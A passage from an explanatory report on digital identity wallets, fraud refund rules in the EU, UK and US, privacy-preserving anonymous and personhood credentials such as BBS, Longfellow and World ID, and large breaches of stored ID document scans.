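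The log and the right to revoke work well if a thief takes Ana's phone. They are less useful if a criminal has tricked the issuer into putting a credential in her name on another phone, because her wallet's log does not show what the criminal does with that credential. She has to find out that it exists and then persuade the issuer to cancel it.

Suspension under Article 5e affects every user of the compromised wallet, including those no criminal has targeted. If a flaw exposes 500 people in a country where five million use the same app, suspension protects the 500, but the rest may have to go back to photographing their documents. A government may hesitate to suspend a wallet on early evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/847* (European Commission, 2025) therefore includes criteria for assessing a breach and procedures for suspending, restoring and withdrawing wallets.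 The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) points out that wallet supervisors must also promptly tell data protection authorities about apparent breaches of personal data.

Article 11 could help Ana if an issuer carelessly attached her identity to a criminal's phone. But it covers only cross-border transactions, such as a criminal using an Italian wallet to open an account in France. If both the wallet and the bank are Italian, she must rely on Italian law. National rules also govern how she claims damages under Article 11. Few countries have delivered a wallet, so these protections are still largely untested.

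### Refunding the money

Most payment laws treat authorised fraud differently from unauthorised payments, such as a transfer by a criminal who has phished Ana's login. The loss may be identical, but her rights are not:

| What happens to Ana | EU now | New EU regulation | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A criminal signs in as her and makes a payment** | refund by the next business day; the bank may claim it back if she was grossly negligent | same deadline, but the bank may withhold the money if it has good reason to suspect gross negligence | refund, unless she was grossly negligent | refund, less up to $50, or more if she reports late |
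| **A fake bank employee persuades her to pay** | no EU-wide right to a refund | full refund, unless she was grossly negligent | refund of up to £85,000, less up to £100 | no general federal right to a refund |
| **Someone posing as her son persuades her to pay** | no EU-wide right to a refund | no new right to a refund | refund of up to £85,000, less up to £100 | no general federal right to a refund |

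*Payment services* (2026), an October press release from the EU's Court of Justice, describes the case of a woman in Poland who was selling something online. A criminal posing as a buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website and used the login details she entered there to take about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court ruled that a bank must refund the customer first and can then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. A bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

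The new regulation would largely undo that ruling. A bank with "objectively justified reasons" to suspect gross negligence could keep the money for up to 15 business days while it investigated, and then refuse to pay. The burden of proof would remain on the bank, but the customer would have to start the dispute. The Court warned about this problem, because many people will not go to court over €700.

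Under Article 59, a bank would have to refund a consumer in full if a criminal posed as one of its employees, using "communication channels attributed to" the bank. The consumer would have to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal.

The wording about channels clearly covers a call that displays the bank's number, but it is less clear whether it covers a caller who uses an ordinary mobile number and claims to work for the bank. If phone companies get better at blocking faked numbers, more criminals will have to call from their own numbers, and banks may argue that those victims have no right to a refund. Article 59 also would not help a company like Fideuram, because it protects only consumers, and it would not help anyone who has paid a fake police officer or relative.

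Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most domestic authorised fraud, whoever the criminal pretended to be. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, sets out the rules. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The victim normally gets a refund within five business days, but the bank can refuse if the victim didn't take enough care, unless a vulnerability made it hard for them to protect themselves. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities. They exclude payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges.

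The regulator originally planned a limit of £415,000 per claim and cut it to £85,000 after objections from the industry, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The cut affects few victims, because more than 99% of eligible claims are below the lower limit, but it matters a great deal to someone who loses the proceeds of a house sale.

In the first 18 months, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The 88% excludes claims that banks judged ineligible, nearly a third of the 438,300 they received. Frontier Economics estimates that 65% of all losses to these scams were refunded, up from 54% before the rules. Individual banks refunded between 21% and 94%, though some of that range comes from differences in how they kept records.

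US federal rules protect customers well against unauthorised electronic payments. A bank cannot make a customer bear more of the loss because she was careless, even if she gave her password to an impostor. But if the impostor persuades her to send the payment herself, she generally has no federal right to a refund. Since 2023, the payment network Zelle has required its member banks to refund some victims of impostors, but this is a private rule that Zelle can change.

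### When both sides made mistakes

Criscione's *The bank must reimburse the customer* reports an Italian case in which a company's legal representative received a fake text message about suspicious access to the company's account. A caller posing as a bank employee, whose number appeared to be the bank's, then kept him on the phone for about four hours and got him to make six instant transfers.

In December 2025, the Milan panel of Italy's banking ombudsman decided that the bank should pay one third of the loss. The customer had technically consented to the payments by entering the codes himself, and the panel found him too credulous in cooperating for four hours. But the bank should have noticed that the account had never made an instant transfer before, and that large sums were going to new recipients in quick succession.

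Article 59 would not have changed the result, because the victim was acting for a company. Under the article, a bank would have to refund a consumer's full loss unless the consumer was grossly negligent, in which case it could refuse to pay anything. A consumer who did what this man did could therefore recover everything or nothing, rather than one third.

Whether a bank must bear a victim's loss may depend on how convincing the fraud was. Letizia Vescovini, a lawyer whom Criscione quotes, explains that ignoring grammatical errors or suspicious links can count as gross negligence, while falling for a sophisticated scam generally does not. Generative AI removes many of those errors at almost no cost. If courts keep to this approach, they should find fewer victims grossly negligent, and banks will have to pay more often.

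### Whether liability makes banks more careful

Banks can do things that customers cannot, such as holding an unusual payment or closing the account that receives it. The main argument for making banks liable for fraud is that they will spend more on these measures if they bear the losses. Suppose a bank's customers lose £200,000 a year to scams, and software costing £30,000 would prevent a quarter of that. The software would save £50,000, more than its price, but the saving would go to customers unless the bank had to refund them.

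Under the UK's equal split, the sending bank would save only £25,000 and might not buy the software. But the split also puts pressure on the banks where criminals keep their accounts, which previously had little financial reason to act.

The British results suggest this pressure works. Frontier Economics estimates that losses were 21% lower in the first year under the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no progress. Banks also told the researchers that the rules led them to add or speed up fraud controls.

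This is good evidence, but it does not show how much of the fall the rules caused. The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period also tend to improve in the next, even if nothing else changes. The 21% covers only scams that victims reported within six months, and investment scams often take much longer to come to light.

Some criminals may simply have moved to payments that the rules do not cover. Losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics' calculation shows how much this matters:

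| Estimated effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in reported scam losses | +73 |
| Banks' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rules caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit including both** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is probably positive, since fraud would likely have grown without the rules, partly because of AI. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how much fraud the rules prevented.

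The regulator has seen no sign that people take less care with money they expect to get back, which is the usual objection to reimbursement. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, but they told Frontier Economics that they find the standard of care hard to enforce, so the rejection rate may be weak evidence of how customers behave. Scam payments did become more frequent again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value frauds such as fake sales. Greater carelessness could explain some of that, but so could criminals asking each victim for several small payments.

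Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund policy, which is a better reason to doubt that refunds had made people careless. People could still become less careful as more of them learn about it. But they would still have reasons to be careful, since victims who get refunds still face distress, paperwork and possibly a £100 deduction.

False claims are another possible cost. Banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they concluded that the customer had invented the scam. A few banks suspect that more claims are false but cannot prove it.

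Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees objected that the British rules put most of the pressure on banks, although many scams begin on online platforms or over the phone. The new EU regulation would spread the responsibility more widely. Phone and email providers would have to take steps to detect and stop impersonation on their services. An online platform that failed to remove fraudulent content after a warning would be liable to the bank that had refunded the victim, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. This should help most with scams that start with a fake advertisement, because somebody can report the advertisement while it is still online, whereas a call in a cloned voice is usually over before anyone can report it.

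## Proving a fact without being tracked

Ana's wallet can prove that she is over 18 without showing a shop her name, address or birth date. But it still has to send the licensing agency's signature, the list of digests that the signature covers, and her phone's public key. In the formats now in use, all three are identical every time, so websites can use any one of them as a serial number to track her without knowing her name.

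### How two shops recognise the same customer

Suppose Ana orders wine from a shop that delivers to her home. Six days later, she uses a gift card to buy an adult e-book from a different shop. Both ask only for proof that she is over 18. Their records would look roughly like this, with the long values cut to four characters:

| | Wine shop, 3 March | E-book shop, 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| **Name and address** | Ana's | none |
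| **Over 18** | true | true |
| **Digest of that fact** | q7Lm | q7Lm |
| **Phone's public key** | 4fT9 | 4fT9 |
| **Agency's signature** | Zc2x | Zc2x |
| **Phone's signature on the shop's challenge** | 8Hbe | Rk5w |

The phone's signatures differ because each shop picked its own challenge, but everything from the credential matches. If the shops compare records, or sell them to the same data broker, the e-book shop can find out who Ana is and the wine shop can find out what she reads. Selective disclosure worked as designed, since neither shop requested unnecessary facts in its age check.

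Less obvious values can link records too. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) gives the expiry time as an example. If an agency issues 10 million licences evenly over a year and records the expiry to the second, it issues about one licence every three seconds, so the time alone nearly identifies the holder. If it records only the date, about 27,000 people share each expiry date.

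### What the issuer can find out

The e-book shop could identify Ana only because the wine shop had her address. If both shops sold only downloads and took payment in gift cards, they could tell that they had the same customer but not who she was. The licensing agency could still tell them, because it knows which signature and public key are hers. Frigo and shelat consider the agency's ability to identify her the more serious flaw, and report that it has delayed some uses of mobile licences.

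An issuer can also track Ana without a shop's deliberate help if the shop's software checks with the issuer each time that her credential is still valid. The issuer then learns where and when she shops. EDPS's *TechDispatch on Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) explains that storing credentials on the phone removes most of the need for such contact, but checks for revoked credentials can make it necessary again. A separate company may run those checks, and it would learn which shops the wallet is used in.

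| Who does the tracking | What they need | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Two shops together** | a value that is the same at both | that they have the same customer, and her name if either shop knows it |
| **A shop and the issuer together** | a value that the issuer recorded when it signed | Ana's name, even if she gave it to no shop |
| **The issuer alone** | a query from the shop at each use | the shop and the time, every time |

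### Single-use credentials

The simplest remedy is to give Ana's wallet a batch of credentials that state the same facts but have different salts, signatures and phone keys. The wallet uses each one once and deletes it, so the two shops have no matching values to compare. This needs no new cryptography, and *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) reports that the first EU wallets rely on it as a workaround.

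The issuer has to do much more work. If 10 million people each use their wallet once a day, the issuer must sign 3.65 billion credentials a year, or about 116 every second. Each phone has to manage hundreds of keys. If Ana's wallet runs out of unused credentials while she has no internet connection, it must either stop working or use a credential twice. Requests for new batches also show the issuer how often she uses the wallet, unless the wallet requests them on a fixed schedule.

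Batches don't protect Ana from a shop that cooperates with the issuer, because the issuer made every credential in the batch and can record that they are all hers.

### Published status lists

A status list lets a shop check whether Ana's credential has been revoked without asking the issuer about her. The issuer publishes a string of bits, one for each credential, and changes a credential's bit from 0 to 1 when it revokes that credential. Ana's credential contains its position in the list. The shop downloads the whole list and looks up that position, so the issuer sees only that the shop downloaded the list.

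A credential's position in the list acts as another serial number, so every single-use credential needs its own position. For 10 million people with 365 credentials each, the list would have 3.65 billion bits, or about 456 megabytes before compression. It would compress well because nearly all the bits would be zeros.

An issuer could publish many smaller lists instead, but then which list the shop checks reveals something about the credential's holder. If a list held 100,000 credentials, including all of Ana's for the year, she would share it with only about 270 other people. Scattering her credentials across many lists would protect her privacy better. Credentials that expire within a day may not need a list, though a thief could use a stolen one until it expired.

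### Signatures that look different every time

In 1985, the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a more thorough solution, the anonymous credential. The holder proves that they have a valid signature without showing it, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the statement being proved is true. *SoK*, a survey of these systems by Bormann and Lehmann (2026), distinguishes signature schemes designed for such proofs from general-purpose proofs about ordinary signatures.

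BBS, named after its inventors Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, is the leading scheme designed for the purpose. The agency has a secret number *x*. To sign Ana's facts *m₁*, *m₂* and so on, it combines them with fixed public values *g*, *h₁*, *h₂* and so on into

B = g · h₁^m₁ · h₂^m₂ · …

It then picks a random number *e* and finds the value *A* for which

A^(x + e) = B

Only someone who knows *x* can feasibly do this for new facts. The signature is the pair (*A*, *e*). When Ana visits a shop, her phone never sends *A*, *e* or *B*. Instead:

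1. The phone picks a fresh random number *r* and computes A′ = A^r and A″ = B^r · A′^(−e).
2. It sends A′ and A″ to the shop.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it computed A″ in this way, from facts that include "over 18: true".
4. The shop checks that A″ = A′^x. It doesn't know *x*, but a mathematical function called a pairing lets it check this with the agency's public key.

The check works because A^x = B · A^(−e), and raising both sides to the power *r* gives A″ = A′^x = B^r · A′^(−e). Since *r* changes every time, the two shops receive unrelated values. The agency can't recognise these values, even though it made *A*.

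Frigo and shelat timed this kind of proof on a server processor, using a credential containing 100 facts. The proof took about 10 milliseconds to make and 8 to check. The timing left out some steps that a real wallet needs, such as checking the expiry date.

### Why the phone's chip matters

So far, nothing in this scheme ties the credential to Ana's phone. She could give copies to a thousand teenagers, and no shop would notice that all the proofs came from one credential. The usual protection is a private key that can't leave the phone's security chip.

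These chips can make standard RSA and ECDSA signatures but can't do the calculations that BBS needs. A shop needs the phone's public key to check an ECDSA signature, and that key would identify the phone. Manufacturers can't easily upgrade chips that people already own. Frigo and shelat found that many agencies have the same problem with the hardware that protects their signing keys. Lehmann and Zacharakis argue, however, that an agency can replace its servers far more easily than a country can replace its phones.

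Their solution uses both kinds of signature. The agency signs with BBS and includes the phone's public key, *Q*, among the hidden facts. The phone's chip makes an ordinary ECDSA signature on the shop's challenge. The wallet then proves that the signature is valid without revealing *Q*, by showing that it knows a secret number *z* for which

zK = αG + Q

*G* is a fixed point on the elliptic curve. The wallet can safely reveal *K* because it comes from the new signature, and the shop can calculate α from *K* and its own challenge. The shop therefore learns that the right phone took part, but not which phone it was. The most compact version of this proof takes 344 milliseconds to make and 54 to check.

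Another variant, BBS#, takes about 70 milliseconds with the security chip in some Android phones, according to an abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025).

### Proofs about ordinary signatures

Frigo and shelat, who work at Google, wanted to avoid changing either the agency's systems or the phone's chip. In their design, Ana's phone keeps an ordinary mobile licence and proves four things about it:

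1. The agency's signature on the licence is valid.
2. The signed list contains the digest for "over 18: true".
3. The licence has not expired.
4. The phone key named in the licence signed the shop's challenge.

The shop sees the agency's public key, the fact, the challenge and the time. The licence, both signatures and the phone's key stay hidden, so the agency can't help the shop identify Ana.

To make such a proof, the software turns all four checks into a very long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. ECDSA uses arithmetic with large numbers, while the hash function works on individual bits. Frigo and shelat prove each part in the arithmetic that suits it, then prove that both parts refer to the same licence. This makes the hash part run almost ten times faster.

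On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, the full proof took 1.17 seconds to make and 0.68 seconds to check. Earlier systems for standard signatures took between about 30 seconds and nearly three minutes. Most of the time is now spent hashing the licence, which can be up to 2,231 bytes long. A simplified 183-byte credential took 0.47 seconds.

Google has since released the system as an open-source library called Longfellow. Lehmann and Zacharakis put its current time at about half a second. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, give rough estimates for several designs. The table combines them with the measured results, which come from different devices:

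| Design | Agency's signature | Time to make a proof | Size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BBS with a compatible phone key** | BBS | about 10 ms | 1 KB | phone chips do not support it |
| **BBS with an ECDSA phone key, small circuit** | BBS | 344 ms | 1.5 KB | agencies need new signing systems |
| **BBS with an ECDSA phone key, no circuit** | BBS | 356 ms | 172 KB | the same, with a much larger proof |
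| **Longfellow** | ECDSA | 400–500 ms | 300 KB | the circuit is complex |

A website can easily handle 300 kilobytes. But a phone held against a reader at a shop counter often sends data at 424 kilobits a second or less, so the transfer alone would take nearly six seconds.

The complexity is harder to judge. A mistake in the circuit could let a criminal prove something false, and the shop would still see a valid proof. Lehmann and Zacharakis point out that such mistakes have repeatedly caused critical vulnerabilities in other systems. They note that attempts to standardise circuit-based proofs have gone on for more than eight years without agreement.

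Longfellow avoids two problems of other designs. It needs no trusted setup, a procedure in which someone generates shared parameters and could forge proofs if they kept the secret behind them. It also needs no long preparation for each credential. Crescent, a rival design, needs 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes of data to prepare a mobile licence, even on a workstation, according to a comparison by eID Privacy (2025), a group working on a proposal for Switzerland's electronic identity.

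eID Privacy's *Longfellow* page also lists the system as safe against quantum computers. That is true of the proof method, but not of the agency's ECDSA signature, so a forged licence could still yield a valid proof. Flamini and colleagues draw the same distinction for current designs in general, which would still protect the privacy of people who use them today.

All these proofs reveal the issuer, which may give away Ana's nationality or university. With BBS, her phone can prove that the signature came from an issuer on a list without showing which one. Flamini and colleagues estimate that the proof would stay below 5 kilobytes for a list of 64 issuers, more than enough to cover every EU country.

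### The dispute over the EU wallet

The EU's 2024 identity regulation requires unlinkability. Under Article 5a, the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers obtain data that allows them to track, link or correlate a person's transactions. It must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability where a service does not need to identify the user. (Until a correction in April 2025, the official English text required "unlikeability".)

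In June 2024, a group of cryptographers argued in *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* that the European Commission's technical blueprint did not meet these requirements. They saw no way to fix it while it relied on ordinary signatures and called for a larger redesign based on anonymous credentials. A month later, *Follow-up to Cryptographers' Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) discussed how to make such credentials work with the secure hardware in phones.

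The Commission kept ordinary signatures for the launch and made zero-knowledge proofs a topic for consultation. In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) said the Commission should consider making these proofs the default for every transaction, even those in which the user has to give their name.

Flamini and colleagues give two reasons why the Commission hasn't adopted zero-knowledge proofs yet. The first is that the main identity credential may use only methods on an approved European list, which does not include these proofs, and must reach the "high" assurance level, which depends on secure hardware that does not support them. The second is that the Commission concentrated on cases like opening a bank account, where the bank needs Ana's name anyway and unlinkability matters less.

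These were good reasons in 2024, but the hardware problem is now much smaller, because Longfellow and the combined BBS designs work with existing chips. There is still no agreed standard that laboratories can test wallets against. ETSI's *Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs applied to Electronic Attestation of Attributes* (2025) is a feasibility study, but by June 2026 ETSI was developing a dedicated standard for the wallet.

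In late 2026, the cryptographers' main objection still applies. The first wallets use batches of single-use credentials, so an issuer and a website can identify a user by working together. Moro (2026) finds that the EU project has shown limited intent to adopt anonymous credentials. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

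Age checks may change first. Flamini and colleagues recommend starting with them because they need more privacy than banking and less certainty about who someone is. The Commission has developed a separate age-verification app, but Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* describes the app's zero-knowledge version as experimental. Yivi has an interest in the comparison because it makes a competing wallet, but that wallet already uses anonymous credentials in the Netherlands, which shows that the technology works in practice.

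### One person, one account

Anonymous credentials can also prove that an account belongs to a distinct human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a response to AI systems that can run thousands of convincing fake accounts. An issuer would give each person at most one credential. Websites could check that a user has one, but could not learn who the user is or track them from site to site, even with the issuer's help.

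To stop one person from opening many accounts, the phone keeps a secret number and calculates a tag for each service:

tag = PRF(secret, service)

PRF stands for pseudorandom function. It always gives the same output for the same secret and service, but without the secret the outputs look random. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the secret in a genuine credential. Here are some shortened tags for Ana and another user, Ben:

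| | Forum | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's first account** | 51d0 | c7e8 |
| **Ana's attempt at a second account** | 51d0 | c7e8 |
| **Ben's first account** | 0b9f | 6a23 |

The forum already has an account with the tag 51d0, so it won't let Ana open a second one. If it bans her, she can't come back under a new username. The forum and the marketplace can't tell that 51d0 and c7e8 belong to the same person.

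To protect privacy, the phone must choose the secret, and the issuer must sign it without seeing it, because an issuer that knew everyone's secrets could calculate all their tags. The wallet must also take the service's name from its web address, as a passkey does. Otherwise, the forum and the marketplace could both call themselves "shared-service" and receive the same tag.

Lost phones weaken the limit. If Ana's secret disappears with her phone and the issuer signs a new one, she gets new tags and can open a second account on every service. Cancelling the old credential would not close her old accounts. With two replacements a year, she could have three accounts on each service after a year. The issuer could let her back up the secret instead, but then a thief might copy it.

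### Fake crowds and named victims

The limit makes large numbers of fake accounts expensive. Suppose a fraudster wants 10,000 forum accounts to post false reviews. If ordinary accounts cost 10 cents each, the total is $1,000. If every account needs a different person's credential and people sell theirs for $30, the cost rises to $300,000.

It does far less to stop someone from impersonating Ana. A criminal can use their own credential to open an account, call it "Ana" and add her photograph. The tag proves only that the account belongs to a person with no other account there, which is true of the criminal. The fraudsters who deceived Fideuram's chairman needed only a handful of accounts and phone numbers, so limiting each person to one account would hardly have slowed them down. A "verified human" badge might even have made the fake chief executive more convincing.

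Bans would work better, because a banned criminal would need another credential to return. That helps later victims, but the first victim may already have lost money.

### World ID

The largest deployed system of this kind is World ID, launched in 2023 as part of the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, now called World. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, was co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. To sign up, people look into a device called an Orb, which photographs their eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a numerical code. The system compares the codes with those of everyone already enrolled and, if they are new, registers a public value derived from a secret on the person's phone. The phone can then prove to an app that its secret corresponds to a registered value, and send a tag specific to that app.

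World uses irises because checking each new person against everyone already enrolled requires very high accuracy. More than 12 million people had enrolled by mid-2025. A face matcher that just met NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 would match each new person to about 1,200 strangers. At Paravision's rate in the Rally, about one in 300,000, it would be about 40. To turn away only one honest newcomer in 1,000, the system would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion.

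Regulators have objected mainly to how the company obtains consent and what it does with the data:

- In March 2024, Spain's AEPD ordered it to stop collecting data for up to three months, after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent.
- In December 2024, the data protection authority in Bavaria ordered it to give people a proper way to have their data deleted.
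- In January 2025, Brazil banned it from paying people for scans, because the money could influence their consent.
- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that it had collected biometric data unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data.

The company says taking part is voluntary and the Orb does not keep people's images by default. In 2024, it began splitting the iris codes into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations, so that no single organisation has a complete code. It argues that the pieces are anonymous. It appealed against the Bavarian order, which it said mostly concerned methods it had already replaced.

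Whether or not the pieces count as anonymous in law, the system must still be able to recognise an iris it has seen before, or it can't stop people from enrolling twice. This conflicts with a right to deletion. If World deleted Ana's code at once, she could enrol again the same afternoon with a new secret and new tags. As a compromise, the company deletes the code after a six-month wait. Someone who repeatedly deleted and re-enrolled could get roughly two sets of accounts a year, which would be little use for creating a fake crowd. The wait therefore seems reasonable, though a regulator might still consider six months too long.

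### Lending, sale, theft and the issuer's power

In May 2023, two months before World ID's official launch, press reports described traders in China selling sign-ups from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya for $30 or less. The credential works once at every service, so a buyer who uses it at 20 services pays at most $1.50 an account.

A key in the phone's chip prevents the seller from making copies, but the seller can hand over a cheap phone or approve requests for the buyer remotely. World has added a check that compares the user's face with a picture taken by the Orb and stored on the phone. This makes it harder for a buyer to use the phone without the seller, but it doesn't stop a seller who stays available to be scanned. The face check also brings back the risk from deepfakes and injected video.

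The holder can also let an AI agent run the account. A forum's operator would know that each account belonged to a different person, but not whether a person wrote the posts.

Having a credential stolen can be worse for the victim than having an ordinary account stolen. If a thief uses Ana's credential to join a marketplace and gets banned, Ana can't join under her own name, because her tag is the same as the thief's. She needs a way to prove the theft to the marketplace, or a new credential.

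The cryptography does not stop an issuer from refusing someone a credential, which could shut them out of every service that requires one. An issuer can also create credentials for people who do not exist. The privacy protections make this hard to detect, because a service can't distinguish an invented person's proof from a real person's. Publishing the number of credentials issued would help, since outsiders could at least notice if a country had issued more credentials than it has adults.

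Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that no single one controls access. But if Ana can get a credential from each of five issuers that don't compare records, she can have five accounts on every service. Five is still far fewer than 10,000, so most services could accept that.

### When investigators need to link uses

Unlinkability also protects people who misuse credentials. Suppose an adult uses a single phone to run a website that answers age checks for children. Shops could block an ordinary credential after seeing the same public key thousands of times, but zero-knowledge proofs make every check appear to come from a different adult. The chip limits the operation to one phone, but at half a second per proof, that phone could answer 172,800 checks a day.

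The conflict is smaller at a bank. The bank has to know its customers' names, so investigators can follow the fraud through its records no matter how private the wallet is.

EDPS accepts that anti-fraud authorities may sometimes need to link transactions by the same user. It says they should do this without identifying the user, and identify someone only if they need to investigate further. eID Privacy's *Overview of Privacy and Unlinkability* (2025) similarly tries to take account of the Swiss government's wish to minimise fraud. There are several ways to allow some tracing:

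| Method | What it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A tag for each service** | one service recognises repeated use | that service can build a profile of the user |
| **A shared tag that changes daily** | all services recognise heavy use within a day | they can also link an honest person's visits on that day |
| **A fixed number of uses** | a service blocks anyone who exceeds the limit | some honest users run out |
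| **An encrypted name in every proof** | a court can identify one user | whoever gets the court's key can identify everyone |

*ARC Cryptography* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes credentials with a fixed number of uses. The issuing server can enforce the limit but can't link any two uses. With a limit of 20 age checks a day, the website that helps children would need more than 8,000 credentials to keep up its 172,800 checks. But if each shop counted separately, the website's operator could use each credential's full allowance at every shop, so the shops would need a shared register of used tags or a central service to count uses.

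A limit on uses seems better for age checks because it makes large-scale abuse harder without letting anyone identify users. An encrypted name is more useful against serious crime, but it means every honest person's proof contains their identity, and its secrecy depends on how well the court protects its key. Splitting the key between several institutions reduces that risk.

### Cancelling a credential without revealing it

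With a status list, Ana has to show the shop her credential's position, which would undo the benefit of an anonymous proof. She can instead prove in zero knowledge that the issuer has not cancelled her credential. In one method, each credential contains a hidden serial number, and the issuer signs the gaps between the numbers it has cancelled. Suppose it has cancelled 120, 455 and 900. It signs the pairs (120, 455) and (455, 900), along with the gaps at either end. Ana's number is 300, so her phone proves that

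a < serial number < b

for some signed pair (*a*, *b*), without revealing any of the three numbers. A thief with credential 455 can't do this, because 455 is not inside any gap.

Frigo and shelat say standard techniques could add a check of this kind to their system, but they leave the measurements to future work, so their published times don't include it.

A dishonest issuer could use the check to identify people. It could give one shop a false list that cancels half of all credentials and see whether a visitor's proof fails. If the visitor kept trying, 23 such lists would be enough to single them out from 8 million people. Wallets can prevent this by accepting only a list that the issuer has published for everyone.

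The check works well when someone knows which credential to cancel. If Ana reports her phone stolen, the agency looks up her credential's serial number and cancels it, and the thief's proofs fail once shops have the new list. The same applies if the agency discovers that it enrolled a criminal in her name.

Revocation doesn't help when the only evidence of abuse is the proofs themselves. A shop may be certain that someone is answering age checks for children, but the proofs contain no serial number to report. Unless the system has a built-in way to trace credentials, or investigators find the operator by other means, the credential will keep working until it expires.

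## Data collection, surveillance and exclusion

Zero-knowledge proofs can stop shops from tracking customers through their credentials, but they don't protect a photograph of a driving licence that a car rental company has already stored. Most identity checks still collect such images, and many also record the customer's device and location. Some people can't pass these checks, however much data they provide.

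### Stolen documents and faces

A company that checks a photographed document receives a full copy of it and may keep that copy long after the check. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen data through a customer service contractor. Discord told The Record that the breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, SecurityWeek reports, but Discord said such numbers were wrong and part of an extortion attempt. The contractor had the photographs because it handled appeals about users' ages, so some of the victims were probably adults who had sent in a document only because an earlier check had misjudged their age.

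A much larger theft came to light on 1 September 2026, when the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada (Krebs on Security, 2026). Krebs traced them to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose scanners check licences at car rental desks, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. IDScan later confirmed that an intruder had been in part of its cloud storage from April to September.

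Nobody has established how many people the breach affected. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports the company's preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million. That estimate could fit the figure of 153 million if every scan counts separately, but only if each person was scanned ten to twelve times on average. IDScan had not seen all the stolen data and did not explain its method, so the true number may well be higher.

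A stolen scan of Ana's licence can supply her details, a picture of the document and a portrait to build a deepfake from, which is most of what a criminal needs to impersonate her in a remote check. Krebs's record had six images, showing both sides of his licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Document scanners use infrared and ultraviolet to look for hidden security features, so a forger could use these images as a template. The images would not help against a bank that reads a passport chip or asks for a signed credential, because a picture contains no private key.

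A face, unlike a licence, cannot be replaced. The security researcher Larry Baldwin told Krebs on Security that the service could endanger people in hiding, such as those fleeing domestic violence, because image-matching software would still recognise them.

### How long companies keep the scans

IDScan kept every record by default, and shops on its cheapest plan could not change this setting, according to Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). Only the more expensive plans let shops delete scans on a schedule or store nothing. Krebs's scan dated from June 2025. If IDScan is right about when the break-in began, the image had by then been stored for about ten months, though the sellers say they had been copying data for more than a year.

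Other vendors aren't much more open. The Industry Group, which tracks makers of identity scanners, looked at 26 of them and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images.

Deleting scans quickly helps, but less than one might expect if nobody notices the intruder. Suppose a company has scanned 100,000 licences a day for three years when a thief gets in, and the thief copies everything for 150 days:

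| What the company keeps | Already stored on the first day | Arriving during the break-in | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 109.5 million | 15 million | 124.5 million |
| **Scans from the last 30 days** | 3 million | 15 million | 18 million |
| **Scans from the last 7 days** | 0.7 million | 15 million | 15.7 million |
| **Only the answer, such as "over 21"** | no images | no stored images | no stored images |

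A 30-day limit prevents about 86% of the loss, and cutting it to seven days prevents little more. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord later tested an age check by the company Persona that could store users' information for up to seven days. That is a sensible limit, but a thief who keeps access for months can still copy each day's scans before the company deletes them. Nexus added nearly 400,000 licences in one 24-hour period, which suggests that its operators were copying scans this way.

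Keeping only the result of an ID check is much safer than keeping a copy of the document, particularly if the scanner does the check on the spot and never sends the image anywhere. A cannabis shop needs to keep only the result. Banks have to keep records of how they identified a customer, but US rules let them record a description of the document, including its number and expiry date, instead of keeping a copy.

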